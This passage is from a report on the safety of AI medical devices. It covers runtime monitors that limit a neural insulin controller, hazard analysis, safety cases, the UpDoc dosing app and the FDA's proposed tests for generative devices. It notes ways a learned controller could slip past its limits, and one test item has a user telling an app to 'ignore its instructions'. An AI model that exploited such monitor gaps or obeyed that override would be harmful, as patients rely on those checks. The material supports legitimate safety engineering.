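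Venugopalan and colleagues use a variant of Simplex in which the simple controller continuously limits the complex one, a neural network. They reason that all correct insulin programs deliver about the same total over a long enough period, because the patient's food and metabolism determine the need, and that the programs differ mainly in timing. The network's total may therefore exceed the simple controller's, but by no more than the background insulin the patient needs in three hours. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the limit is 3 units. If the network wrongly predicts a meal, the body's own glucose production gradually uses up the extra insulin.

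The researchers tested this on 21 virtual patients. They also made the neural network request ten times its normal dose:

| Controller | Average time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
| --- | --- |
| Simple controller alone | 82% |
| Neural network without the limit | 88% |
| Neural network with the limit | 87% |
| Tenfold doses without the limit | 0% |
| Tenfold doses with the limit | 78% |

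The limit reduced performance by less than two percentage points when the network worked properly, and it prevented a disaster when the network commanded a tenfold overdose. But that is a crude fault, and a network that delivered all the insulin the limit allowed just before the patient went for a run could still cause low glucose. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subtler attacks.

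Only one person used the complete system. In a week with the neural network, he spent 97% of the time in range, and the simple backup controller's commands replaced the network's 27% of the time. The backup's quality therefore mattered for everyday treatment as well as for emergencies.

### When the monitor must act

A simple calculation gives the point at which a monitor has to step in. Suppose glucose below 70 mg/dL is dangerous, glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, and it takes 25 minutes to detect the fall and for the response to take effect. Glucose drops by another 50 in that time, so the monitor must act at

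70 + 2 × 25 = 120 mg/dL.

If the monitor always acts at 120, a faster fall defeats it:

| Fall per minute | Level at which the monitor should act | Glucose 25 minutes after acting at 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mg/dL | 95 mg/dL | 95 mg/dL |
| 2 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL | 70 mg/dL |
| 3 mg/dL | 145 mg/dL | 45 mg/dL |
| 4 mg/dL | 170 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL |

If glucose falls by 3 mg/dL a minute, it drops below 70 mg/dL after about 17 minutes, 8 minutes before the device's response takes effect. A maker could assume the worst case and set the device to always act at 170 mg/dL, but it would then withhold insulin from people whose glucose was normal and steady, which would raise their average glucose.

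Adjusting the threshold to the rate of fall seems better, but measuring that rate takes time too. Venugopalan and colleagues' system warns patients of low glucose by fitting a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extending it 15 minutes ahead. If glucose is steady for 15 minutes and then falls by 3 mg/dL a minute for 5 minutes, a line fitted to five evenly spaced readings falls by only 0.6 mg/dL a minute. With a shorter window, the system would respond sooner but would also register more sensor noise as a fall.

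The 25 minutes may also be optimistic. A pump can't take insulin back, and an injection can take up to six hours to absorb fully, so stopping the pump may not stop glucose from falling. The monitor also needs to track insulin that has yet to act and, if necessary, tell the patient to eat sugar. Its threshold needs a separate margin for sensor error. If the sensor reads 10 too high, a monitor set to act at 120 acts at 110, and the patient's glucose falls to 60.

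*Model-driven safety analysis of closed-loop medical systems* (Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, 2014) applies similar reasoning to opioid pumps. Patients press a button for pain relief, and too much of the drug can stop their breathing. In the proposed system, a sensor measures blood oxygen and a supervisor program stops the pump if the level falls too far. Pajic and colleagues use a model of the patient to estimate a critical time. The pump stops soon enough if the sensor, program, network and pump together take no longer than this. In the glucose example, the critical time from a glucose level of 120 is 25 minutes at the assumed rate of fall and 17 minutes at the faster rate.

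### What a proof establishes

A formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tested. For instance, engineers can prove that a monitor never lets a dose above the limit reach the pump, whatever the neural network outputs. They don't have to list the network's possible outputs, so such a proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that deals directly with unspecified behaviour.

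Pajic and colleagues used a model checker, software that explores every sequence of events possible in a simplified model, to show that the pump stops when the patient's oxygen reaches the alarm level and that it cannot reach the critical level. Venugopalan and colleagues proved properties of actual program code. Short programs are easier to prove correct, and they had reduced the function that calculates the dose to 25 lines, against 1,192 in a widely known open-source system. They rewrote the critical parts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were all correct, but the bugs were in parts that seemed less important, such as user settings, which interacted with the dosing in ways nobody had noticed.

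The researchers translated the code between Dafny and the app's language by hand, so the proof applies to the app only if the two versions match. They assumed that the phone's operating system, the sensor and the pump hardware work correctly. A proof that the patient is safe also requires a correct model of the patient, a hazard that the sensors can measure, and a fallback that is itself safe.

The patient model is the hardest of these to justify. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its insulin controller keeps glucose within a safe range for every patient who fits a simple three-part model, as long as the patient's characteristics, meals and estimation errors stay within stated bounds. The controller doesn't need to be adjusted for each patient. The conditions are physically sensible. For example, the body must clear insulin fast enough once the pump has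 stopped. But the only outside disturbance in the model is a meal, which can only raise glucose. The model has no separate term for exercise, although exercise caused all the long mismatches in the week that Venugopalan and colleagues reviewed.

Singh and colleagues also assume that the estimation error never exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, about 1 estimate in 370 would exceed that bound. If they were also independent, a sensor that reads every five minutes would produce such an error on most days. The theorem is still correct, but its assumptions would regularly fail. Singh and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, where it stayed within the safe range.

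A monitor also depends on its sensors. Venugopalan and colleagues' proof concerns the patient's true glucose, but it assumes the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated limits. If a blood-pressure monitor and its controller share a sensor that reads 20 mmHg too high, the monitor will approve the wrong dose. A separate sensor helps with this fault, but not with dangers that neither sensor measures, such as internal bleeding while the drug keeps the patient's blood pressure on target.

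Limits are harder to build into conversational devices, because no sensor measures whether a sentence will mislead a patient. A maker could have another language model review each reply. This may catch many errors, but the reviewer would also be a learned component whose reliability nobody can prove.

### When stopping is dangerous

The fallback is easiest to choose when one action is safe in almost any situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of an aircraft backup system that rolls the plane and pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. Stopping an opioid pump is fairly close to such an action, since the patient may be in pain but is more likely to keep breathing. The supervisor's connection to the pump can fail, so a designer could make the pump stop unless the supervisor regularly renews the pump's permission to run.

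The same design could kill a patient who depends on noradrenaline, because the drug wears off within minutes. A ventilator that stops is even more dangerous. The FDA therefore allows a fallback mode to continue treatment at a preset level.

Choosing the fallback dose can be difficult. Suppose a controller has given 12 micrograms of noradrenaline a minute for an hour. Its sensor then starts to read too low, and the controller raises the dose to 25 before the device detects the fault. If the fallback mode keeps the latest dose, it continues the overdose. Returning to 12 is a better guess, but it would be too little if the patient had also become sicker. The maker can test both rules on virtual patients, but neither will be right every time.

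Insulin is an intermediate case. Too much can kill within hours and too little within days, which is why Venugopalan and colleagues' system stops the insulin first when it cannot explain a fall in glucose. They found, though, that stopping was not always appropriate. It adds to the danger if the patient's glucose is high and little insulin remains active. The right fallback may therefore depend on the patient's state, which makes the backup more complex and harder to verify.

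### UpDoc

UpDoc applies the same separation to conversations with patients. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker announced it in June 2026 as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. Patients report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice, text or manual entry. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm calculates the dose. The algorithm is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same instruction.

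The FDA's decision summary from December 2025 describes a conversation service and a clinical service but never mentions a language model. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics infers from public documents that the model passes structured facts, such as a glucose reading, to the dosing rules.

The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjustment. UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, lists further limits:

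| Situation | What UpDoc does |
| --- | --- |
| Any dose change | Limits it to 20% up or down, unless the clinician sets another limit |
| Increases | Waits 3 to 10 days between them, as the clinician decides |
| Repeated decreases | Asks the clinician to review the case |
| A symptom listed in the treatment plan | Follows the plan, which may mean a new dose or a lock |
| A symptom not listed in the plan | Locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |

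The last row is a good example of how to handle unspecified situations. An unlisted symptom ends the automatic treatment, so nobody has to work out the right dose for every possible symptom. UpDoc's predicate, an older dosing program, included no questions about symptoms.

The FDA's decision summary marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The evidence consists of software documentation, cybersecurity work and human factors tests with patients and clinicians. The FDA concluded that these users could perform all critical tasks safely. The summary does not give the number of participants or a figure for how accurately the app records what patients say.

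A small clinical trial preceded the product. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 39 adults with type 2 diabetes at Stanford to a voice adviser or ordinary care for eight weeks, and analysed the 32 who completed enrolment. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the adviser and more than 56 days without it. Glucose control was adequate in 81% of the adviser group and 25% of the ordinary-care group. The adviser made an average of 7.3 dose changes per person, compared with 1.6 in ordinary care, which probably explains much of the benefit.

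Participants had 11 episodes of mild low glucose with the adviser and 10 without it. Nobody had a severe episode, but only 16 people used the adviser, so the result is compatible with a risk of up to 17% over eight weeks. All participants spoke English, and they reported most of the data themselves. The adviser ran on Amazon's Alexa with fixed rules, before UpDoc adopted language models. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for frequent, rule-based dose changes than for UpDoc's current way of talking to patients.

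### Changes authorised in advance

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. The plan lists future changes the maker can make without a new submission, along with their tests and limits. It covers default settings, new insulin products, extra dosing features, changes to the screens and languages, and new ways to enter data.

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and the core clinical decisions unchanged. All automated tests must pass, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. These strict conditions are practical because the dosing rules have right answers that a computer can check.

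Some of the permitted changes still affect safety. The maker may update the highest dose that clinicians can configure and the definitions of symptoms, such as those of low glucose. It may also add Spanish or Mandarin, in which the app could misunderstand patients more often than in English. The plan requires expert review and, depending on the risk, new human factors tests. None of the plan's categories covers replacing the language model. Before replacing it, the maker would have to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the law requires a new submission.

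### Risks that remain in the conversation

The deterministic rules depend on the data they receive. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the rules may treat a normal reading as a high one and raise the dose. The 20% limit keeps each increase small, but four in a row would take a dose from 20 units to 41, in as little as nine days if the clinician allows one every three days. This could happen if the app repeatedly made this error with the same patient, and only the maximum dose or a correctly reported low reading would stop the increases.

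Requiring exact matches in testing can't rule out misheard readings. If the app records 300 spoken readings correctly, it may still mishear up to 1% of similar ones, which is up to three or four a year for someone who reports daily. The app could repeat each number for the patient to confirm. Patients can also avoid the problem by sending readings directly from a meter, which UpDoc supports.

Missed symptoms are harder to control. The lock for unlisted symptoms works only if the conversation service recognises that the patient has reported one. A patient might mention feeling "a bit wobbly after lunch" while answering a question about meals, and the app might record only the meal. Dose limits don't make up for this, because the mistake may be to continue the usual dose, which is within the limits.

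The app can also relay the instruction to the patient incorrectly. If the rules correctly produce 14 units but the app says 40, the patient may inject almost three times the right dose. A maker can guard against this by taking the number on the screen directly from the rules and blocking any spoken dose that differs. It is harder to stop the language model from answering a question outside the rules, such as whether to skip tonight's insulin after vomiting. The safest answer is probably a fixed instruction to contact the clinician, but the software first has to recognise such a question.

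## Hazard analysis and written safety arguments

UpDoc locks when a patient reports an unlisted symptom because its designers realised that symptoms matter. Engineers have to identify a hazard, or at least its general kind, before they can build a limit against it. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a device could cause harm.

### Broken parts and unsafe commands

Failure-mode analysis starts with a device's parts. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* lists the parts of an infusion pump as a computer, a pumping mechanism, sensors, an alarm, and the controls and display. The analyst asks how each part could fail and what the failure would do to the patient. This method works well for faults such as a stuck motor or a silent alarm, so the maker of an automated pump still needs it.

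Accidents also happen when every part works. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false landing signals as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software met its requirements, which did not mention the false signals. An analyst who looked only for parts that might fail would have missed the problem.

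System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead. A device can go wrong for many reasons but can affect a patient in only a few ways, such as raising a dose. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller gives it when it causes a hazard, doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. An analyst can therefore study what happens if a neural network raises the dose at a bad moment without knowing why it would do so.

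Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting the method, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't prove that fewer patients will come to harm. Their better evidence comes from cases where analysts studied a system without knowing about an accident it had already had, and only STPA found the cause.

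### One command of an automated pump

An analysis of the blood-pressure controller begins with the losses to prevent, such as a stroke or organ damage, and the hazards that lead to them, here a blood pressure that is too high or too low. The analyst then draws who controls what. The controller commands the pump and gets feedback from the pressure sensor. The nurse supervises the controller and gets feedback from its screen, its alarms and the patient. She is a controller too, so her commands go through the same four questions:

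| Type of unsafe command | Controller raises the dose | Nurse switches to manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given when wrong | The sensor reads too low and the true pressure is on target | The controller is working and she has no manual dose ready |
| Not given | The pressure is falling and the patient needs more drug | The sensor is wrong and she leaves the controller running |
| Wrong time | A second increase comes before the first has taken effect | She acts after the pressure has been dangerous for 20 minutes |
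| Stopped too soon or too late | The dose keeps rising after the pressure reaches the target | She returns to automatic mode before anyone fixes the sensor |

The last step is to look for causes. Those in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) include late or missing feedback, conflicting commands, poor communication between controllers, and an incorrect process model (a controller's picture of what it controls).

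The first cell of the table covers, for example, a colleague lowering the patient's bed but leaving the pressure sensor on its pole. The sensor is then too high relative to the heart, so it reads 7 or 8 millimetres of mercury too low for every 10 centimetres of excess height. The controller raises the dose, although the sensor, software and pump all work as designed.

The nurse may fail to step in because her own process model is wrong. Perhaps nobody told her about the bed, or she believes the controller checks its sensor. Each cause suggests a requirement. The device could compare its reading with an automatic cuff every 15 minutes, and the screen could ask staff to check the sensor's height after any move. The scenario also belongs in the takeover test.

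STPA still requires imagination, since somebody had to think of the bed, and it doesn't give a probability. It also only partly suits conversational devices. An analyst can put the command "tell the patient to inject 14 units" through the four questions, but a free-form answer to a patient's question could contain almost any instruction.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Car makers face a similar problem with automated driving. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the intended function is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. For example, a car might brake hard because its camera system misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle.

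The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer improves the function or restricts where it operates, then tests the result. The developer searches for unknown ones by means such as long road tests and randomised simulations, and engineers can then deal with those they find as known scenarios. The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small, though the unknown group need not be empty.

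This way of thinking transfers well to medicine. The lowered bed is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thinks of it or sees it happen, and a known one afterwards. But searching for unknown scenarios is harder in medicine than on the road. A test car can cover a great distance in traffic with a driver ready to brake, and its cameras record most of what mattered. In medicine, the recordings may not show a patient's internal bleeding. Very sick patients also deteriorate for many reasons, so staff may not recognise that the device contributed, and a missed eye disease may not show for years. Silent running and virtual patients can serve some of the purpose of road testing, with the weaknesses already described.

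### The probability of an unlisted event

Medical device makers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues (2024), in *A Farewell to Harms*, explain its chain of events. A hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard, and the situation may then lead to harm. The probability of harm is often split in two:

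P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. If a misplaced sensor leads to an excessive dose in 1 of 200 sessions, and 1 in 500 of those doses causes a stroke, the risk of a stroke from this cause is 1 in 100,000 per session.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an event that isn't on the list, and the figures for listed events may be less informative than they seem. Gorczyca and colleagues note that the "probabilities" in risk files are often just positions on a company's own scale. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose maker had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They argue that probabilities suit events that vary randomly, and that the behaviour of software and people does not.

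Human error is especially hard to quantify. *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 79 techniques for analysing human reliability. Many practitioners have moved from calculating error rates towards describing errors, largely because the calculated rates were so uncertain.

Under ISO 14971, a maker that cannot estimate the probability of harm must list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate the risk. This is sensible, but almost any unexpected behaviour in a pump that delivers a powerful drug could cause death, so severity alone gives little help in deciding what to fix first.

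A maker can sometimes estimate the combined probability of everything it hasn't listed. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once. If the controller runs silently for 2,000 sessions and staff record 14 kinds of unexpected situation, six of them only once, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is roughly 6/2,000, or 0.3%. The estimate requires independent, representative sessions and staff who notice surprises, and it doesn't measure how harmful the next surprise will be. But if new kinds keep turning up, the maker has a reason to continue searching.

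### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

A safety case combines these analyses into a structured argument that a device is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)*, its defining feature is that it argues about outcomes, so showing that the maker followed the required steps isn't enough. The evidence can be anything relevant, such as a proof about a runtime monitor or the results of a takeover test.

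Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a simplified example for an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three claims support it, that the maker has adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before developing these any further, the engineers have to write down what could make the argument wrong:

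| Doubt | Response in the example |
| --- | --- |
| The design document may not match the pump as made | Argue from the engineers' qualifications, independent review and document control |
| Someone may modify the pump | Reject the doubt, citing tests that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Staff may use the pump in unplanned ways | Train users and audit how they use it |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Argue that the search was rigorous, and set up a system for reporting new hazards |
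| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | Add the hazard to the list and a fourth claim to the argument |

The response to the fourth doubt, about unspecified behaviour, is the weakest. A careful search by qualified people makes a complete list of hazards more likely but can't show that the list is complete. In the example, the search missed a hazard that a report about earlier pumps revealed. The reporting system is therefore an essential part of the argument, although it produces evidence only after patients have started using the pump.

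### The FDA's request for infusion pumps

American regulators have tried safety cases on one kind of device, the infusion pump. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that makers submit one with a 510(k) application. The agency had found problems with the pumps' software, usability, reliability and manufacture. In some reports, makers had given the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these cases to design problems that the makers could have corrected.

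The FDA defines the pump system to include the user, the patient and the surroundings, so a safety argument about the hardware alone is not enough. RAPS reports that the agency also wants a separate safety case for each newly developed pump. This discourages makers from copying an old argument.

An FDA branch chief judged the early safety cases for infusion pumps inadequate, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Studies comparing injuries from pumps approved with and without a safety case are hard to find. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show whether safety cases reduced injuries, because the FDA asked for better testing at the same time.

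### York's methods for learned and autonomous systems

The University of York has published two methods for building safety cases. One of them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers a learned component. Its six stages deal with scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components (2025)* explains that engineers may have to go back one or more stages, for instance if the trained model fails a requirement and they need different data.

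SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. The maker defines the operating context, looks for hazardous scenarios there, and argues that the system also stays safe if it leaves that context. *The Safety of Autonomy (2024)*, an article from York, explains why the surroundings matter. London's driverless Docklands trains have a good safety record on tracks with controlled access and signalling, whereas a road vehicle meets far more varied conditions. Like the trains, the eye test works in fairly controlled conditions, while a controller in intensive care has to handle more variation, as a road vehicle does.

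### The AI Clinician

The most detailed published medical use of AMLAS concerns the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns the actions that earn the highest total reward. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the system assigns a patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline.

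The developers of the Artificial Intelligence Clinician restricted it to decisions that clinicians made fairly often, as they explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis (2019)*. This protects patients from bizarre doses, but not from bad decisions that are common.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions, using expert opinion and the literature. They then counted how often clinicians had made them:

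| Hazardous decision | Occasions when it was possible | Clinicians made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no fluid and no blood-pressure drug when average pressure is below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum drug dose when pressure is above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when pressure is 55 or less and pressure in the central veins is also low | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose when pressure is normal and the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

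The original AI Clinician made three of these decisions significantly less often than the clinicians had. The difference was not significant for the third decision in the table, which had by far the fewest occasions.

The researchers then retrained the software, whose reward had originally depended on whether patients survived for 90 days. They subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. Among 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original software recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The retrained version's total was 12% lower than the clinicians', but only about 6% lower than the original software's.

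A penalty therefore discouraged the four decisions without preventing them. This may be because the software gives the same advice to every patient in a state, even though some may be above a threshold and others below it. A fixed rule could block the maximum drug dose whenever pressure exceeded 95, but Festor and colleagues point out that some patients, such as certain people with bleeding around the brain, may need an unusually high pressure.

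The clinicians' figures may count some correct decisions as hazardous. Doctors left low pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps on purpose, and the records probably included some dying patients despite efforts to exclude them. In such cases, the software would have lost points for good treatment.

Retraining lowered the estimated value of the software's treatment from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' treatment scored about 0. Festor and colleagues consider the loss slight and expected, since the new score includes the penalties. They did not assess how patients would have fared on the recommended treatment, so these figures are not evidence that the treatment would save lives.

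The study supports one part of a safety case, the claim that the software's recommendations include four specified hazards less often than clinicians' decisions did. It doesn't cover data management or testing in hospitals, and the researchers counted the hazards in the same records they used for training. It also couldn't reveal hazards beyond the four specified. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the approach can work for any system of this type, provided researchers can define the undesirable behaviour.

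### Autonomous pumps in intensive care

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence for Patient Care*, by human factors researcher Mark Sujan and colleagues, uses an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care as its reference case. It analyses the difficulties the pump would create for staff and develops example strategies for dealing with them. The work on such pumps also included interviews with 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators, who discussed how people should interact with the pump, gaps in regulation and what should happen after an incident. This work can help identify possible hazards and requirements, but it doesn't measure how safely anyone would use a pump.

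Sujan and colleagues have compared two methods that could extend such an analysis, though they applied them to patients who deteriorate after surgery. The first, SHERPA, breaks work into steps and checks each step against a list of standard errors. For a nurse checking the blood-pressure controller, possible errors would include omitting the check, doing it too late, checking the wrong thing or misinterpreting what she sees.

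The second method, FRAM, is used to study how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. For example, a nurse may check the controller whenever she has time between treating other patients. On a busy night, two patients need her at once, so she checks it half an hour late, when the colleague who lowered the bed has gone home. Everyone has behaved reasonably, so an analyst looking only for errors might miss this combination. The same researcher applied both methods in the comparison, so it is not an independent test of which one finds more hazards.

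### When the conclusion comes first

Manufacturers write safety cases to sell their devices, which gives them a reason to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. Hawkins reports that Leveson has criticised safety cases on similar grounds, including confirmation bias and the habit of writing them after the design is finished.

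*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems? (2018)* adds another published criticism, that safety cases handle uncertainty poorly. Suppose the top claim depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, although a reader who checked them one at a time might find each one convincing.

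Hawkins would have engineers record doubts at each level while they can still change the design, and then have independent reviewers look for more. *Assurance 2.0 (2020)* goes further and proposes a countercase, a full argument that the device is unsafe. For the blood-pressure controller, a separate team would make the strongest case it could that nurses will miss a wrong sensor reading.

These remedies are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Hawkins applied the method only to the simplified pump and left validation to later work. Even in that example, the response to the second doubt seems overconfident. People with diabetes have used home-made software to control commercial insulin pumps, so a determined critic would not have accepted that nobody could credibly modify one.

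Automatic checks can find some gaps. Gorczyca and colleagues built a tool that can check whether each risk in a file has a corresponding control, but not whether the control is adequate. In *LLMs as Judges (2025)*, a language model found that an infusion-pump safety case had no evidence to support its claim about preventing excessive doses. That omission is serious but easy to find. It is much harder to decide whether a test with 15 nurses is enough to support a claim about takeovers.

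Researchers could test the remedies directly by planting flaws, such as an omitted hazard or a test that doesn't support its claim, in several finished safety cases. They would then randomly assign reviewers to read the cases with or without a countercase. The main result would be the share of planted flaws each group found, but researchers would also need to count the sound arguments that reviewers wrongly rejected.

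## Examining a device as clinicians are examined

Doctors pass examinations on a sample of medicine and work under supervision for years before they treat patients alone. They don't have to prove that they can handle every patient they might meet. In its 18 August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA explores whether makers could show that a device is safe in a similar way.

Makers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. This is hard with a generative device because a maker can't draw conversations at random from real use before anyone uses the device, and because somebody has to judge every open-ended answer. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's reason for looking beyond this method, which is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs "for such testing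 to be practical". The number of possibilities isn't quite the problem, though, because by the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 randomly drawn conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, however many different conversations are possible.

The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The law firm Covington & Burling says formal policy may be months or years away. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the firm notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later.

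### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the scale of autonomy described at the start of this report, from non-directive information to full autonomy. The other is how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. Innolitics relays several of the agency's examples:

| | Milder consequences | Severe consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
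| Directs a person | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts on its own | Antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A function could move up the grid if its users are less able to judge its output. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether advice to patients carries more risk than advice to professionals, because patients are less able to tell whether it is reliable. The agency raises the same question about generalists and specialists. The law firm WSGR points out that a function that only reports a measurement can also be risky if its users cannot check it.

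Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The grid uses autonomy in place of probability, since a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the device. That is reasonable only if the overseer catches errors. If nurses miss nine in ten of a device's mistakes, supervision prevents only a tenth of the harm, so the device belongs close to a fully autonomous one on the grid, and its maker shouldn't get a lower position just by appointing a supervisor.

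Covington lists three questions the FDA has not settled: which generative functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each region of the grid requires, and how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes.

### Ten elements of an examination

Evaluation before sale would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running the device on standard, reusable tests outside the clinic. The FDA wants makers to test the finished device, not the foundation model (the general-purpose model it is built on), which can behave quite differently. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes Unpacked, Limbic's therapy agent, in which one layer of software checks each message from the patient and another checks each draft reply before the patient hears it. The language model between them is replaceable, and its own scores would be a poor guide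 to what gets through the checks.

A hypothetical phone app asks people about their symptoms, then tells them to go to an emergency department, see a doctor within days or stay at home. The app directs action and a mistake could be fatal, so it sits high on the grid. The elements below are the FDA's, as listed by Innolitics, and each has an invented test to show how the app could be examined.

| Group | Element | A test for the app |
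| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | A man with indigestion mentions an aching left arm in his sixth message |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user tells the app to ignore its instructions and write a prescription |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | A rash could be harmless or serious, depending on how it looks |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A woman with a severe headache is 34 weeks pregnant |
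| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | A user writes only "my stomach hurts" |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | A parent reports a temperature of 104 without giving the scale |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A user who reads poorly has to understand how soon to seek help |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | The same symptoms arrive many times, in different words and order |
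| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Users differ in age, dialect and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, spotting tool errors, pausing for human approval | Needed only if the app can act, for instance by booking an appointment |

The FDA would count too much caution as a mistake, as well as too little. An app that refuses reasonable questions fails the scope element, and one that sends everybody to hospital fails on escalation. Unnecessary referrals add up quickly. If 5% of 10,000 users have an emergency, and the app recognises 95% of emergencies and correctly reassures 80% of everyone else, it misses 25 emergencies and sends 1,900 people to hospital unnecessarily, about four in five of all those it sends.

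Because the app's answers vary, its maker has to test each case many times. If the app mishandles the man with the aching arm in 1 run out of 20, a tester who tries the case once has a 95% chance of missing the error. Twenty runs reduce that to 36%. Those runs still cover only one kind of patient, so the maker also needs many cases.

The agency's proposed rules for scoring are sensible. Makers would set methods and pass marks in advance, take their marking schemes from clinical guidelines or have experts validate them, and use judges independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. But the FDA has not said how a maker should choose a pass mark, the gap Lenz criticised. An overall average would be a poor choice, because a device with perfect scores on nine elements and 50% on recognising danger would still average 95%.

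### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA would add a second stage with real or realistic use. It lists five forms, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients, and would not require the last in every case:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs from past patients, with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
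2. In shadow deployment, the device works on current patients but nobody caring for them sees its output. This is the silent running described earlier.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or the device produced the answer.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, patients or clinicians use the device while researchers follow what happens.

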